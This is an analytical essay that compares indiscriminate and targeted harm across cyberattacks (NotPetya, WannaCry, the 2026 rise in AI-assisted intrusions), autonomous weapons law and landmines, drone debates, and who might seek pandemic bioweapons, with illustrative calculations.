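NotPetya struck on 27 June 2017, the day before a Ukrainian national holiday. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could not get their data back. In February 2018 the White House attributed it to the Russian military, described it as part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine, and called it "reckless and indiscriminate". In 2020 the US Justice Department charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over this and other attacks.

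NotPetya hit Ukraine first and most widely. *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Greenberg, 2018) describes damage to Ukrainian hospitals, banks, power companies and most government agencies. NotPetya also crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck, and the Russian state oil company Rosneft reported an attack. Greenberg cites a White House estimate of $10 billion in total damage. According to the 2020 indictment, three of the victims together lost nearly $1 billion. One of them, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, lost the use of its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week.

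People disagree about whether the GRU intended the international damage. Craig Williams, a security researcher at Cisco, told Greenberg that the Russians knew how far the harm would reach and wanted to punish anyone who did business in Ukraine. If he is right, the GRU had a very wide target and overshot it somewhat. If the international damage was an accident, the GRU was targeting only Ukraine and failed to confine the damage there. The public evidence doesn't show which is true, but the damage to Rosneft suggests that the GRU had poor control either way.

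WannaCry, six weeks earlier, had no obvious target. It locked files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment to unlock them. The United States and Britain attributed it to North Korea. In England it disrupted about a third of National Health Service (NHS) hospital trusts, although the NHS was not a specific target. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, estimated that hospitals had to cancel more than 19,000 appointments. *A Retrospective Impact Analysis of the WannaCry Cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur et al., 2019) found fewer admissions at the infected hospitals but no rise in deaths.

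The attack could have been worse, but on the first day a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, triggered an off switch in the program, apparently without knowing what it would do. Estimates of the worldwide cost range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion.

The WannaCry attackers collected only about $140,000. The British health department put the cost to the NHS alone at £92 million, several hundred times as much. Herley's models assume that attackers take roughly what their victims lose, and WannaCry is an exception. The attack failed as a business, but somebody who only wanted to cause damage would have counted it a success. Models of profit-seeking criminals may therefore overstate the capability that such a person needs.

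### What these cases can establish

The two attacks with confined damage took patience and skill, while the two with unconfined damage did far more harm, which seems to support the strong version. But all four attackers were states. Their success shows that they had enough capability, not whether someone with much less could have done the same.

In the notation used earlier, NotPetya shows that N(s), the capability needed for indiscriminate harm of severity s, was no higher than the GRU's capability when s was about $10 billion. Stuxnet shows that D(s), the capability needed for discriminating harm, was no higher than the combined capability of its developers when s was about 1,000 centrifuges. Both are upper limits, but the strong version needs a low upper limit on N(s) and a high lower limit on D(s) at the same severity. Evidence for a high lower limit on D(s) would have to come from capable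 attackers who tried to discriminate and failed. Stuxnet and NotPetya also differ too much in severity for a fair direct comparison of the effort behind them.

Comparing different attacks by the same organisation is more informative. The 2020 indictment also accuses the GRU officers of attacking Ukraine's electricity supply. In December 2015, one of those attacks cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional companies. The GRU could therefore disrupt chosen organisations before it released NotPetya. Like the Syrian government's use of unguided bombs, NotPetya does not prove that its creators lacked the skill to discriminate.

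North Korea also used both approaches. A criminal complaint that the US Justice Department made public in 2018 accuses the programmer Park Jin Hyok and others of taking part in WannaCry and in the 2016 theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. The thieves prepared for about a year and took nearly 600 times as much as WannaCry brought in. WannaCry involved less visible preparation but probably did more total harm, at least on the higher estimates. Among these cases, this is the best evidence for the strong version, because the same organisation was behind both attacks and the indiscriminate one was more severe.

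The comparison is still weak, because getting stolen money out of a bank is difficult for reasons that have little to do with sparing bystanders. Also, other people had done some of the preparation for WannaCry's developers.

### Creating a tool and reusing one

WannaCry depended on code the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed. The *Washington Post* reported that the agency had used it for more than five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the code in April 2017, a month before WannaCry. Microsoft had already released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it. The National Audit Office concluded that the affected NHS bodies could have protected themselves with relatively simple steps.

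Symantec's investigation gives a rough idea of how much the leaked NSA code contributed to WannaCry. Symantec found that the same attackers had used an earlier version between February and April 2017. It was almost identical but lacked the leaked code, and Symantec found only a handful of affected organisations. The May version reached more than 200,000 computers. The attackers and most of the program were the same, so most of the difference came from the leaked code, which the attackers had not written.

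N(s) therefore needs to be split into two quantities. The first is the capability required to create the means of causing harm s from nothing, and the second is the capability required to cause the same harm with tools that other people have already made available. WannaCry shows that the two can differ greatly. It doesn't show that the first is low, because the NSA, which wrote the reused code, is among the most capable organisations in the field. Nor does it show that the second is very low, because the people who reused the code were experienced state hackers who had already robbed a central bank. NotPetya's developers also used leaked NSA code, and added a good deal of their own.

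There is some evidence that one person can create a program that does widespread damage. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released an experimental program that spread out of control and disrupted about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet. Estimates of the cost started at $100,000 and ran into the millions. This supports a low N(s) at a modest severity, far below $10 billion, on a network whose users had few defences.

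Reusing attack tools probably helps indiscriminate attackers more than discriminating ones. The part of Stuxnet that damaged centrifuges was specific to one plant, so it would have been of little use against other targets. A more general part of the program exploited a flaw that criminals were still using in 2017, seven years after its discovery, according to the security company Kaspersky. But an attacker with a fixed target can use a published tool only if that target is still vulnerable to it.

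A published tool also works on fewer systems as people install fixes, and those that remain vulnerable are increasingly neglected and poorly defended. This is partly why reusing a tool takes less capability than creating one. It then matters how quickly attackers can find the vulnerable systems, and AI may help them find them faster.

### The rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, published a warning about AI-assisted attacks, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The agency had seen more of these attacks since September, in several sectors, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were combining cheap AI models with automated tools that security professionals had built to test defences.

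The agency said these tools work faster and search more thoroughly than people working without them, at little cost. But it found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that standard security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. In an earlier assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC had similarly expected AI to increase attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes.

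The attackers reused other people's tools to exploit familiar weaknesses, and AI reduced the labour involved. In Herley's terms, the cost of attacking one more organisation fell, though the methods were no better than before.

The NCSC did not publish a number, but *Recent Trends in Leaks of Personal Data Through Unauthorised Access*, by Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission, gives a preliminary count of reports from companies. The commission received fewer than 200 reports a month from April to June 2026, then 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The October figure is about 52 a day, five times the daily rate in September. *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com, puts the total since April at 2,094, compared with 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year.

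There were more breaches in October than in April, but they were not typically larger. Of the 633 whose size companies could report, 588 (93%) affected 100,000 people or fewer, compared with 94% in April. Breaches affecting more than a million people rose from six in April to 22 in the first half of October, roughly in proportion to the smaller ones. These proportions could still change, because companies did not yet know how many people another 197 October breaches had affected.

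The number of reports is also an unreliable guide to the number of attacks, because a company and the contractor that handles its data may both report the same breach. The effect could be large. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), a Jiji Press article, says that a single attack on the Japanese data service KARTE on 13 November led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, which is more than the total number of reports to the regulator between April and mid-October. The article also describes a survey by MM Research Institute, a private firm, that counted 237 breaches in all of November. The regulator had 830 reports for half of October, so the two sources are evidently not counting the same thing.

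### Who the victims were

If standard precautions would have prevented nearly all the attacks that the NCSC saw, the victims must have had gaps in their defences. Even a prominent organisation can have such gaps, because it can own thousands of systems and neglect one of them, and an attacker who searches exhaustively may find it. Martin mentions that one of the automated tools was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October.

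The attackers do not seem to have chosen victims at random, either. In MM Research Institute's survey, breaches at companies that provide cloud services to other businesses stayed below 10 a month until the summer, then reached 52 in November. The institute thinks attackers are seeking out places where personal information accumulates. This targeting is broad, because the attacker wants a large store of data and may not care whose it is. The harm falls on the provider's clients and their customers.

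The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government and Private Sector* (2026) warned on 5 December of AI-assisted campaigns dating back to at least October. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. The victims were in several critical sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement. People still pick the targets, according to ThreatRoundup's *AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026), which summarizes other reporting on the warning.

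Someone who attacked a police force may have wanted that force's files, or may have tried a thousand organisations and got into that one. The FBI's list of sectors does not distinguish between these cases. The list is also not evidence that AI can now defeat the hardened, or well-defended, targets that OpenAI's cyber thresholds mention, because a government agency may be important without being well defended.

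### How much of the rise was due to AI

No public source gives the share of these attacks that involved AI. The British and American agencies describe AI-assisted attacks but don't count them, and the Japanese regulator's count of breaches doesn't mention AI. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks, had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The share can't be calculated from this because there is no figure for all the attacks the agency responded to.

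Japanese officials became more confident about AI's role during the autumn. ScanNetSecurity (2026) reported that on 26 October the National Cybersecurity Office described the use of AI as a possibility. By 5 November the office considered it likely that attackers were using AI to research targets and break in, according to the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). This judgement does not establish how many attackers use AI.

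Hiroaki Kuramochi, chief technology officer of the security company LAC, looked at the first part of the Japanese surge and was more doubtful. He told Yoshikawa (2026), in *Why Is Unauthorised Access Surging?*, that the cluster of announcements in late September largely reflected when companies had finished investigating and chosen to disclose. He knew of no public evidence that AI agents had played a part in those cases, though he expected AI to reduce the time and expertise that attacks require. He spoke on 6 October, before the regulator published its October figures. Disclosure timing explains those figures less well, because companies must report a breach to the regulator within three to five days of discovering it.

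British officials were also cautious until quite late. On 3 November the head of the NCSC warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. But Martin's earlier article, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), notes that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of software flaws companies were finding. Three weeks later the agency reported the marked rise since September. Both statements can be true if AI-assisted attacks grew from a small base, or partly replaced attacks that people would otherwise have done by hand. In the second case, AI's share could rise quickly while the total number of attacks rose much less.

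Even a careful count of confirmed cases would probably be biased. The NCSC says current tools are easy to detect because they generate so much activity, and warns that future ones may be stealthier. Investigators are therefore more likely to recognise AI in a clumsy mass attack than in a quiet intrusion against a single target, where a skilled attacker may have used AI only to prepare.

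## Autonomous weapons: recognising who may be attacked

The destructive part of Stuxnet ran only on equipment arranged like that at Natanz. Its developers could describe their target precisely enough for a program to recognise it without their help. An autonomous weapon relies on a similar description. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), such a weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Its sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or radar reflections, and it strikes when the measurements match a stored "target profile". The person who activates it doesn't choose the exact target, time or place of the attack.

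Armed forces already use weapons of this kind, mostly against incoming missiles, radars and warships, and mostly in places without civilians. An operator can nearly always step in. A profile can work well for a warship, because few other things resemble one. It is much harder to write a profile for people who may lawfully be attacked, because they can look just like people the law protects from attack.

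### What an attacker has to judge

The laws of war bind the people who use a weapon, so a commander can't hand the legal judgement over to a machine. The ICRC considers each strike by an autonomous weapon to be an attack that begins when somebody activates the weapon, although states and lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. On the ICRC's view, the commander must be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might carry out while active would be lawful, whoever or whatever triggers it. That requires at least three kinds of judgement.

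The commander must first distinguish fighters from civilians. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and whether an act counts as direct participation can depend on why the person does it. In an example from the ICRC, soldiers may attack a civilian who is stealing weapons from a military base to help the enemy, but not one who is stealing them to sell for personal gain. Under Additional Protocol I, a person is presumed to be a civilian in case of doubt.

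Fighters are also protected once they surrender or are too badly hurt to defend themselves. States have not agreed on a single way to surrender. Belgium and France, among others, treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A wounded soldier may lie still, gesture incoherently or crawl towards the enemy for help. The ICRC warns that large numbers of weapons unable to recognise surrender or serious injury might leave no survivors, which could violate the ban on "denial of quarter", or fighting on the basis that nobody will be spared.

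Finally, the commander must judge proportionality, weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Both change with time and place. A street that is empty at night may be crowded in the morning, and the value of destroying the same type of vehicle may vary greatly from day to day. Sometimes a commander can consider several strikes together. If autonomous weapons attack the radars of an air-defence system, for instance, the commander may count the value of disabling the whole system. When strikes are not connected in this way, each possible strike needs its own justification.

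### Detecting a person and judging a person's status

A system that only has to detect people can search its sensor data for the typical shapes, temperatures and movements of human bodies. Developers can collect many labelled examples, and anyone who looks at an image can usually check whether the system got it right. But a person's legal status depends partly on facts outside the image, such as what they intend or which side they are on.

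Missing facts limit how accurate any system can be. Let q be the share of people producing a particular set of sensor readings whom it would be lawful to attack. The system can't tell these people apart, so it must treat them all alike. It is wrong about a share 1 − q of them if it attacks and a share q if it holds fire, so its error rate for those readings can't fall below the smaller of q and 1 − q.

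Suppose 70% of soldiers who make a certain movement with a rifle are about to fire and 30% are putting the rifle down to surrender. A system that attacks whenever it sees that movement will attack a surrendering soldier three times in ten, even if it detects soldiers perfectly. More computing power won't help if the sensor readings are the same in both cases. The system needs more information, perhaps from another angle or a few more seconds of watching. Detecting a person is easier because most clear readings are enough to tell whether someone is there, so better sensors and more training examples can remove most of the errors.

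If an attacker doesn't care who is hurt, the weapon only has to recognise that a person is present. A discriminating attacker also has to tell people apart, which is Herley's sorting problem again, with the added difficulty that the sensors may be unable to distinguish some of them.

The perception argument shows that success at detecting people is poor evidence of success at judging whom it is lawful to attack. It doesn't show that a machine would do worse than a soldier, because a frightened soldier looking at the same movement may also guess wrong, and the ICRC acknowledges that these judgements are already complex for humans.

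The gap also depends on the type of target. The ICRC notes that a weapon that looks for the sonar signature and shape of a particular military submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, whereas one that looks for utility trucks used by soldiers could easily attack similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. Tanks, warships and military radars are what lawyers call military objectives "by nature", meaning that they are military regardless of how they are being used. Recognising one of these objects therefore largely establishes its status. A truck, hotel or bridge becomes a military objective only through its use, location or intended purpose, and may stop being one an hour later.

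The ICRC considers using a weapon equivalent to firing blindly if the user can't understand, predict or explain what it will attack. It is particularly worried about weapons that keep learning after activation and about swarms whose collective behaviour nobody can forecast. Such a weapon might recognise objects extremely well and still be indiscriminate under the legal definition, because its user could not direct it at a specific military objective.

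### Mines as autonomous weapons

The anti-personnel mine is a much simpler weapon that acts on its own. It explodes in response to the presence, proximity or contact of a person, but it cannot detect anything else about them. The ICRC calls mines of this type "rudimentary autonomous weapons". ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025*, the annual report of an international campaign against landmines and cluster munitions, describes landmines as inherently indiscriminate because nobody can deploy one to target a specific person.

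A mine can't tell soldiers from children, but the army that lays it can partly make up for this by controlling who comes near. If only enemy soldiers ever cross the field, the mine will hit only soldiers. Rules that states agreed in 1996 relied on this idea and called for fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines remained active. But a fence works only while somebody maintains it, and mines can outlast the war they were laid in. Most states decided restrictions were not enough and in 1997 agreed to ban mines designed to be set off by people. The ban does not cover anti-vehicle mines.

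Human Rights Watch (2025), summarising the Monitor's findings, reports that mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,279 people across 52 countries and areas in 2024, of whom 1,945 died. Civilians made up 90% of recorded casualties, and children 46% of those whose age was known.

Preliminary figures for 2025 are similar. Norwegian People's Aid's *New Data Shows Thousands of Civilians Killed and Injured by Landmines* puts the total at more than 5,000 casualties, over 90% of them civilians. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026) covers only 40 countries so far, and the researchers expect to revise the numbers as more reports arrive, so the total does not mean that casualties fell.

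The high civilian share is not an error rate for anti-personnel mines. The totals also include casualties from anti-vehicle mines and from munitions that failed to explode when fired or dropped. Armies may not report all their own losses, which would inflate the civilian share. And once the soldiers have left, nearly everyone who walks across a minefield is a civilian. This last effect results from the weapon's design, since a mine cannot detect that the war has ended.

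The ban has not ended the use of mines. According to Human Rights Watch, the armed forces of Myanmar, Iran and North Korea laid new anti-personnel mines in 2024 or the first half of 2025, and non-state armed groups used landmines in at least 13 countries. These users evidently did not consider the weapon's inability to discriminate a sufficient reason to give it up.

### The 2026 argument about drones

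In 2026, people who follow AI risk debated whether drones could become a weapon of mass violence before they became good autonomous weapons for the battlefield. Those who thought so started from the competition between armies, which want drones that depend less on a human pilot because defences against drones have improved. To destroy a defended military target, an autonomous drone has to find it, distinguish it from other things and get past people trying to stop it. A drone that threatened civilians at random would need less autonomy, because any person would count as a target and most civilians have no defences. People who held this view therefore expected such a drone to be possible sooner.

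Its proponents add that a developer could save money by leaving out the ability to discriminate. They worry that states will develop the technology for war or deterrence, that mass production will make it cheap, and that other groups will then obtain it.

The conclusion about autonomy is plausible, but the argument compares two cases that differ in more than one way. The military target is chosen and defended, while the civilians are neither. Much of the additional autonomy might be needed to get past the defences rather than to discriminate. Recognising a tank may even be easier than recognising a lawful human target, for the reasons the ICRC gives. A cleaner test would compare a drone that attacks anyone in an undefended crowd with one that attacks only the fighters in it. The two tasks would then differ only in whether the drone has to recognise a person's status, and the perception argument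 gives good reason to expect a wide gap between them. The harms compared should also be equally severe, and the loss of one defended vehicle is hard to compare with a threat to a whole population.

Critics raised several objections:

- **Cost.** Each small drone can harm only a few people, so violence on a large scale would take a great many of them. Someone would have to pay for the drones and for the engineering needed to make them work together.
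- **Detection.** A programme of that size would need skilled people, repeated testing and large purchases. Security services have a good record of catching groups that have to coordinate, and the more complicated the plan, the more chances they have.
- **The incentives of rival states.** States have mostly kept their most destructive weapons to deter each other. A weak state might want such drones to threaten retaliation against a stronger one, without ever intending to use them first. Armed groups that govern territory also have a lot to lose from retaliation.
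- **Simpler violence.** Someone who is willing to hurt anybody already has less complicated ways to do it, so autonomous drones might add little to what that person could do.

The first two objections concern how much capability indiscriminate harm requires, and they don't refute the gap between N(s) and D(s). If large-scale drone violence requires a state's resources, then N(s) is high at that severity, but D(s) could be far higher. The fourth objection supports the strong version of the claim at lower severities. If random violence is already simple, as critics say, then N(s) is low, and there is reason to expect that autonomous drones would give little uplift to a person who wants only to cause a small amount of random harm.

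Proponents argued that nuclear restraint owes a lot to luck, because nuclear weapons require rare materials and heavy industry that few can obtain. If many more governments and groups had a comparably destructive weapon, restraint by nearly all of them would not be enough. Proponents also expected the cost objection to weaken as armies began to manufacture autonomous drones in bulk, much as longer-range drones had become cheap enough to spread to armed groups. The same difference between creating a tool and reusing one mattered a great deal for WannaCry. But the comparison probably overstates how quickly the cost would fall, because software costs almost nothing to copy, while every drone has to be built, stored and moved.

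Some critics doubted that there would be much demand for drones that attack everyone, because armies usually want to hit enemies who live among people they would rather not harm. But as in civil wars, that reason for restraint does not apply to someone whose aim is terror, or to a government that wants only to threaten.

These arguments do not establish how likely such attacks are. The proponents have a good argument about which capability will arrive first, but the critics have good reasons to think that capability would still be demanding on a large scale.

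### Can precise weapons spare civilians?

Some people expect drones and autonomous weapons to make war less dangerous for civilians. The RAF bombed whole cities partly because its crews couldn't find particular factories. A modern drone can hit one fighter and spare the person standing nearby. Its pilot is out of danger and can take time to look, unlike a soldier who may be shot while hesitating. If a precise weapon kills civilians anyway, the attacker will find it harder to blame confusion or poor aim.

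Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has extended the argument to autonomous weapons. He argues that a robot need not put its own survival first, so it can hold fire where a soldier would shoot in self-defence, and that it won't act out of fear or revenge. The US government similarly argued to UN negotiators in 2018 that autonomous functions could reduce civilian casualties.

Precision helps an attacker reach the target and confine the effects, which are two of the three targeting tasks. It helps less with the third, identification, and it doesn't affect whether the attacker wants to spare anyone. The Russian drone attacks in Kherson, in southern Ukraine, are a grim example.

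The UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reported in May 2025 that Russian drones had killed nearly 150 civilians in and around the city of Kherson since July 2024 and injured hundreds more. Human pilots flew the drones and watched their targets through live video. The commission found that the pilots had deliberately attacked civilians and that a primary purpose of the attacks was to spread terror. It concluded that Russian forces had committed war crimes and the crime against humanity of murder. In October 2025 it reported that similar attacks in two neighbouring provinces were driving people from their homes.

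The pilots aimed at these civilians, whom they could see, so the attacks were deliberate and not indiscriminate in the legal sense. The harm was also discriminating in the sense used here, because the pilots picked out a person or vehicle, reached it and largely confined the damage to it. But many different civilians would have served the purpose, so the pilots did not need to find one named person. They also did not need to identify correctly who could lawfully be attacked in order to spare everyone else.

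The Kherson attacks therefore show that precise weapons don't protect civilians from an attacker who wants to hurt them. They aren't evidence of what autonomous weapons can do, because people recognised the targets. Each attack also needed a pilot's attention, so in Herley's terms the attacks were not scalable. People worried about autonomous drones expect software to remove that limit.

The case for precision is strong when attackers want to spare civilians, but it doesn't automatically extend to autonomy. The ICRC argues that the duty to take feasible precautions may require a commander to choose a weapon that lets a person intervene before the strike instead of an autonomous one, if the commander could use it and the intervention would reduce harm to civilians. Supporters of autonomous weapons would need to show that the software judges who may be attacked at least as well as a person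 with the same precise weapon. Comparing the software with an unguided bomb, or with a soldier under fire, would set too low a standard.

### The Red Cross position and the UN talks

AI companies' capability thresholds do not cover autonomous weapons, so the main attempt to limit these weapons is a negotiation between governments. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

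The ICRC (2026) proposes new binding rules that would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to attack people directly. Other autonomous weapons would be lawful only against objects that are military objectives by nature. Users would have to keep them away from civilians, limit how long and over what area they operate, and supervise them so that a person could intervene.

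These limits closely follow the perception argument. They would allow autonomous weapons to attack objects whose appearance largely establishes their status, but not people, whose status is often unclear from appearance. The restrictions on time and place would help separate civilians from the weapon, as a fence separates them from a minefield, and like a fence they would protect civilians less if nobody maintained them.

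The ICRC also wants governments to act early. States banned certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had fielded them, and the ICRC counts these among the most successful weapons bans. States seeking to ban anti-personnel mines had to persuade armies to give up a weapon they already used, and some military powers still refuse to do so before their rivals.

From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on draft elements of a possible agreement. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the ICRC praised the draft for prohibiting weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, and for requiring human judgement and control. But the draft did not ban weapons that target people, and it no longer included a provision restricting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. The ICRC asked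 governments to add the ban and restore the provision. Without them, commanders would have to decide case by case whether a weapon could distinguish lawful human targets, which is the hardest recognition task.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript, without deciding whether an eventual agreement would be binding. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, describes two proposals for negotiating a treaty. Seven countries wanted 25 days of talks and a draft in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, which Løvold takes as evidence of broad support for international controls.

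The CCW's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a majority was not enough at their review conference in November. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented the conference from authorising treaty negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and raised procedural objections. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

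The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. Governments will decide whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after the drafting. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules.

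## Biological weapons: who would want them and who has managed

A contagious disease is very hard to confine and may spread to the attacker's own side, so it is of little use to anyone who wants to harm only chosen targets. Someone who doesn't care who dies might still want it, but would need to be able to make and use it.

Kevin Esvelt (2022), in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, argues that governments have no good use for agents that could cause a pandemic. Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls them "strategically useless to nation-states" because they spread slowly and kill indiscriminately. A government at war wants to weaken its enemy in time to affect the fighting, and it wants its own people to survive. Some terrorists care about neither. Esvelt sorts the people who might take an interest into four groups, with rough guesses at their numbers:

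| Group | Number | Reason for interest | Can others deter them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful nations | Fewer than 15 | Knowledge | Yes |
| Rogue states | Fewer than 10 | Deterrence | Yes |
| Extremists | More than 1,000 | Coercion | Somewhat |
| Zealots | More than 1,000 | Mass death | No |

"Knowledge" here mostly means well-intentioned research on natural pandemics. Extremists would want the weapon to threaten people, whereas zealots would want to use it. Esvelt's zealots include apocalyptic cults, radicals who hope to bring down industrial civilisation and a small fraction of mass shooters. In the earlier notation, a government would usually need D(s), the capability to harm only the chosen targets, while a zealot would need only N(s).

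### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union's enormous biological weapons programme is the obvious difficulty for Esvelt's claim. It lasted 65 years and involved 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff, according to a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of the main history of the subject, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg, Zilinskas and Kuhn, 2012). Leitenberg, Zilinskas and Kuhn conclude that the government spent billions of rubles on research that added nothing to the country's security.

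President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how Soviet leaders secretly decided at about the same time to expand theirs. They signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972, but the programme continued until after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

Nobody outside the Russian government knows what the Soviet biological weapons were for. According to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not establish whom Soviet leaders meant to attack, or in what circumstances. They did find things that helped the programme. In the late 1960s the United States ran a disinformation campaign falsely implying that it had a secret biological weapons programme, which may have strengthened existing Soviet suspicions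 that it had one. Zilinskas adds that Soviet biology was backward at the time, and that scientists who wanted to modernise it played "the military card" to get support.

A government can therefore build such weapons because it mistrusts a rival or because its scientists want funding, even if it has no sensible plan for using them. Esvelt accepts this and cites the Soviet programme as evidence that states may pursue this research "against their own interests". That reading is fair, but it makes Esvelt's claim hard to test, because any government that builds the weapons can be called mistaken. A realistic Soviet plan for gaining something from a pandemic would be evidence against the claim, but the archives that might contain one are closed. The programme also covered many kinds of biological weapon, while Esvelt's claim concerns only those that could start a pandemic.

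So the claim that these agents are useless to states survives the Soviet example. It gives little assurance that states will leave them alone.

### Deterrence as a motive

A government that only wants to deter its enemies has less need for a weapon it can aim, because its enemies only have to believe that it has the weapon and might use it. Esvelt thinks rogue states might want pandemic agents as a deterrent, but doubts that anyone would believe they had them without independent proof, because it is easy to pretend.

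The political scientist Gregory Koblentz argues in *Pathogens as Weapons* (2003) that the secrecy around biological weapons programmes weakens deterrence. The Soviet programme is an extreme case. Soviet leaders may have wanted the means to retaliate if the Americans attacked first, but weapons kept secret could not deter such an attack. Koblentz concludes that biological weapons do not provide the same deterrent benefits as nuclear weapons, but are extremely difficult to keep from actors who want to overturn the existing order.

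A threat to start a pandemic may also look like a bluff, even to enemies who believe the weapon is real, because the disease might come back and kill the people who released it. The threat is more believable from a regime that expects to fall anyway.

Terrorists have tried the same kind of bluff. In November 2001 Osama bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons "as deterrent". Peter Bergen, an American national security analyst who recounts the episode in CTC Sentinel (2026), thinks bin Laden's claim to have nuclear material was almost certainly false.

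### Motive and ability

Zealots, by contrast, would not be bluffing and have little to lose. How dangerous they are depends on how many of them could carry out an attack.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this argument in general terms in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He imagines that physicists had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Most people would never want to destroy a city, but a few would, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. He finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

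The danger depends on how many people in this group are also what he calls "empowered actors", meaning people who have the means. When only nine governments have nuclear weapons, there may well be none. If anyone could make one, the entire apocalyptic residual would be empowered. Threats of punishment would not help much, because these people would act even if they were certain to be caught.

The size of the overlap that civilisation could survive depends on how much harm each attack does. Bostrom compares two imaginary technologies, each taking five semi-skilled people a year of work. If the result is one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it is a disease that could kill billions, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years, because one success would be enough.

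Bostrom also explains why making murderous motives rarer would not help much. Nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require to devastate civilisation; it could be one or thousands. If every order of magnitude is equally likely, the chance that R willing attackers are enough is proportional to the logarithm of R. Halving the number of willing attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 reduces that logarithm from about 3.9 to 3.6, so the risk falls by only about 8%. Bostrom's own estimate of the reduction is 5% or 10%.

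Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that no such technology is coming. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that he had yet to see any data series showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage, and he warned against making policy around unlikely extremes. His warning deserves some weight, because Bostrom's main remedy for this kind of danger is surveillance thorough enough to stop anyone who starts preparing an attack.

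In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, applied the argument to AI. He suggests that motive and ability may be negatively correlated. A person who could cause a plague today probably has a doctorate, a stable temperament and a promising career to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the discipline to get that training. Amodei fears that AI will "break the correlation" by giving the loner the capability of a trained virologist. He expects that if many malicious people had an easy way to kill millions, one of them would eventually do it.

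### An example with invented numbers

Imagine a country of 100 million adults, of whom 10,000 are able to cause mass death with a biological weapon. One adult in 100,000 would want to. The expected number of people with both motive and ability is

number of able people × share of able people who have the motive

If motive and ability are independent, able people have the motive as often as everyone else, so the expected number of people with both is 10,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.1. The chance that the country contains anyone with both is therefore about one in ten.

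Now suppose that AI gives the ability to another 990,000 adults, who are typical of the population. A million people are now able, a hundred times as many as before. How much the danger grows depends on how common the motive was among the original 10,000:

| Motive among the original 10,000 | People with both, before | People with both, after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.01 | 9.9 | About 990 times |
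| One in 100,000 (independent) | 0.1 | 10 | 100 times |
| One in 10,000 | 1 | 10.9 | About 11 times |

The country ends up with about ten dangerous people in every case, because nearly all of them are newcomers. The cases differ in how many it had at the start. If Amodei is right that experts rarely want to kill, today's risk is very low, and AI could multiply that risk by far more than it multiplies ability.

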